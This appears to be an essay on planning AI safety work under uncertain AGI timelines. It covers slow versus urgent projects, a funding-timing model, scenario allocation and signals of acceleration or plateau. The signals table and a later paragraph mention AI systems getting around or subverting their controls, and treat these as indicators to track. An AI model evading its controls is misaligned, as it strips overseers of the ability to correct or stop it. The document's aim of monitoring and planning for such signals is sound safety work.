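Ord uses a book as an example of a project that people may give up too easily. A book takes about five years to have an impact, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first. If the book would then be useless, this risk lowers its expected value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if, before counting that risk, it is more than 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project.

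This result depends on the forecast, and on Kokotajlo's from early 2026, the book would keep less than half its value. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because few people are doing it. If that tripled the quick project's value, the book would have to start out worth 3.75 times the quick project's original value. Ord thinks advantages of this size are fairly common. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

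Ord has seen slow projects succeed during his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can achieve a lot, but we can't tell from them how often such projects fail.

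To plan for a late arrival, Ord would have people rely less on plans tailored to today's companies and governments, and spend less time following daily AI news. He also warns against giving up principles to please whoever is currently in charge, since other people may be in charge when it matters.

### Who prepares for what?

Ord wants each plausible date to have somebody preparing for it, but he doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or reach high office in ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. This fits Forethought's view that different kinds of workers have the most leverage at different dates. The danger is that everyone makes the same choice without noticing what others are doing.

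Cotton-Barratt also warns against choosing a plan mainly to avoid feeling foolish later. Years spent on a project that AI made obsolete would feel wasted, even if the project had been a good bet. He expected the fear of feeling foolish to also discourage people from preparing for AI to arrive early, so it is a poor guide to whether to plan for an early or late arrival.

Ord suspects that safety specialists do too little slow work, while governments pay too little attention to the chance that AI will arrive soon. He considers the governments' mistake the bigger one. He is less sure about the specialists, because it is hard to know what they are all working on.

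There is little evidence on whether the safety field has bet everything on advanced AI arriving early. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of people doing other safety work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. Because policy work is often slow, this growth is weak evidence that the field hasn't made that bet. But the estimate sorts people by type of work, which doesn't show what timeline they are planning for. A policy researcher could be drafting an emergency law or starting a twenty-year career in government.

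In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field, the typical respondent's middle estimate for when AI could do over 90% of jobs was 2033. Only 22% gave it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. People with these beliefs have good reason to support five-year projects, but the survey doesn't show whether they do. Funders could provide better evidence by recording when each grant has to produce results and publishing the totals.

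Even the strictest current federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act draft, would take 18 months to bring most of its measures into force. That delay makes sense only if lawmakers expect to have that long.

### Should urgent work come first?

Some people argue that urgent work should come first because switching from it to slower work later is easier than the reverse.

This is a good argument for postponing work that can wait. If a country needs two years to design a new unemployment scheme and has a ten-year plateau in which to do it, starting in the third year may do little harm. But some work can't be hurried later. Suppose a training programme would make a field of 100 researchers grow by 20% a year. After ten years, the field would have 619. If the programme started three years late and the field didn't grow until then, it would have only 358, and reaching 619 by year ten would require growth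 of 30% a year.

The rule can also postpone slow work indefinitely. AI could have been two years away in each of the past several years, and the same may be true next year. Ord nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close. He now often meets people working on the greatest risks who say the book inspired them. Anyone who puts urgent work first should therefore set aside a fixed share of effort for slow projects that would lose a lot of value if delayed.

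### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how quickly to spend money on AI safety. In its model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder spends some on research and some on influencing how companies and governments develop AI, and invests the rest.

Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. Safety advocates' influence over particular companies loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because those companies may fall behind others.

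Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, *S*. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance of success follows the S-shaped curve described earlier:

1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. For each year, the model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year. It gives later years slightly less weight because another catastrophe might come first, then adds up the results. The best spending plan has the highest total.

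The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI as likely as not by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its funds a year. If safety is hard, a funder has little reason to save when AGI is close. When AGI is decades away, the funder does better to save until it can afford enough work that each addition makes a large difference.

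Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a warning that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. The expected chance of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months, and by 56% if it could spend a fifth in the last year. For example, a 20% chance of success would rise to about 27% or 31%. This suggests that recognising a warning and having a plan for it could be very valuable, although no real warning would give an exact date.

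A reviewer also found that the calculated value of spending after the alarm changes with the units used for money, which it shouldn't. Cook replied that the main spending results don't include spending after the alarm. The 36% and 56% figures do include it, so they are less reliable than the table.

The model relies on guesses. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. The estimate of available money drew on the fortune behind FTX, which collapsed a month later. The model also leaves out research paid for by others, which the paper describes as the model's biggest weakness.

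The reviewer's broader objection was that real funders react to one another. Suppose two foundations agree that urgent work needs $30 million. They will spend $60 million if each assumes the other will pay nothing, and nothing if each expects the other to pay for everything. Cook thought the main funders shared a goal and would behave much like a single funder. That is less plausible now than it was in 2022, because governments and companies also fund safety research. Funders who want to use such a model should at least tell one another what they plan to spend.

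### Turning this into a plan

A plan can begin with a one-page description of each scenario. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the slowest plausible path to AGI and a fast one, then looks for early signs that would tell them apart. Planners can do the same for a fast takeoff, a moderate one and a plateau.

The next step is to estimate how much work each scenario will receive in time to help. If returns are logarithmic and success depends equally on work in every scenario, one more unit of work on a scenario is worth that scenario's probability divided by the total work on it. The best division makes this figure equal across scenarios, which happens when the total work on each is proportional to its probability.

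The following numbers are invented.

| | Probability | Researcher-years others will do in time | Relative value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 300 | 4.0 |
| Moderate takeoff | 50% | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| Plateau | 30% | 1,500 | 1.2 |

An organisation with 20 researchers should put all of them on the fast takeoff. But after 700 more researcher-years of that work, another researcher-year on the plateau would be worth as much as another on the fast takeoff. A field of 1,100 people working only on the fast takeoff would reach that point in under eight months. Small organisations can therefore specialise, but they need to know what the rest of the field is doing.

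This calculation treats every researcher-year as interchangeable, so it misses projects that must start now to be ready in time. For each project, planners should also write down when it has to be finished, what would be lost if it were delayed by a year, and which assumptions it depends on. Sarma and colleagues point out, for example, that strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if AI comes soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. They would build some things whatever happens, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.

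### Signals of acceleration and of a plateau

Planners need to decide which signals would change the plan before the evidence arrives, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some experts expected AI research to speed up rapidly and others expected it to level off. The first group could blame AI's struggles with a task on poor software tools and expect quick improvement, while the second could respond to more automation by saying that those tasks were the easy ones. Each group should therefore say in advance what it expects to see by a certain date.

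| Signal | Suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more than half of AI research | Acceleration | The tasks left to people may still set the pace |
| AI completes software projects that take people several weeks | Acceleration | Tests favour tasks with clear instructions and checkable results |
| Capability scores rise faster over several releases | Acceleration | The cause may be a jump in training compute that companies can't repeat |
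| Companies keep their best models to themselves for longer | Acceleration | They may be worried about misuse or short of chips |
| AI gets around its controls more often | Acceleration that oversight can't match | Companies may be running more agents or detecting more incidents |
| Scores on hard, private tests stay flat for a year | Plateau | Companies may have better models that they haven't released |
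| AI does more of the research, but progress gets no faster | Plateau | One missing ability may be holding everything up |
| Spending on chips and data centres falls | Plateau | Investors may have lost confidence for other reasons |

Sarma and colleagues propose the first two signals as reasons to reconsider plans that assume AI will come late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking cases of AI subverting its controls, how researchers spend their time, and how much research spending goes to capital. It recommends that companies and independent groups collect these figures, with government support.

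The early signs may come from the easier parts of research. Toner and colleagues roughly rank research tasks by difficulty, from engineering and running experiments to proposing ideas and directing a research programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and AI may show little progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before it can do them all. How quickly AI moves from one level to the next may therefore be more informative than its score at any one level.

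Looking for the cause of a signal can prevent mistakes. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in spring 2026, Todd warned that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later study made that explanation much less likely for the acceleration at Anthropic. Changes in how people measure progress can also look like progress. Globaia notes that Epoch AI recalculates its whole capability index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. A shift of that size matters when a new record is only five points above the last one.

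The mood among experts is a particularly poor signal. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes many experts as sceptical about short timelines in 2025, then suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Meanwhile, AI itself had steadily become a bit more useful every month. Researchers' impressions of their own work are more helpful but can also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025.

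The most dangerous mistake would be to read the start of a fast takeoff as a plateau because the leading company was using its best models only for its own research. Toner and colleagues consider such secret acceleration possible and note that outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Flat public scores should therefore count as evidence of a plateau only if independent investigators with access to the companies also see little progress.

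### Review dates and how far to move

An organisation that reviews its plan once a year takes six months on average to act on a new signal, and a three-month takeoff could be over by then. Quarterly reviews cut the average delay to about six weeks, so they are a sensible minimum while a fast takeoff remains plausible. Some signals, such as AI doing half of a company's research, should prompt a meeting within days.

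Sarma and colleagues advise against letting any particular signal automatically trigger major decisions, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But small, reversible steps can be automatic. When a signal appears, staff could contact the companies involved and prepare emergency grants while leaders decide whether to cancel other projects.

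How far planners should shift effort depends on how strongly the evidence favours one scenario. Suppose they give a fast takeoff a 20% chance and then see a signal that is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to 43%. A second signal of the same strength would raise it to 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two benchmarks that jump because of the same new model should count as roughly one signal.

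An organisation also has to protect slow projects from false alarms. It might commit 60% of its budget to projects that it won't interrupt without very strong evidence, review another 25% every quarter, and hold 15% in reserve to respond to a warning, which is between the 10% and 20% reserves that Cook and Corlouer tested. If signs of acceleration appeared, the organisation could spend the reserve on supervising AI that does AI research and start no new slow projects. If a plateau seemed likely, it could move the 25% it reviews quarterly into training, treaties and long-term research, and keep a short emergency plan in case progress resumed.

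An organisation should require less evidence to respond to acceleration than to respond to a plateau. If it takes an extra year to notice a plateau, it loses one year out of many, and its urgent work will still have trained people and produced some useful methods. But a three-month delay in noticing a fast takeoff could use up all the time available. One strong, well-checked sign of acceleration should therefore be enough to release the reserve, while moving people out of urgent work should wait for at least a year of consistent evidence.
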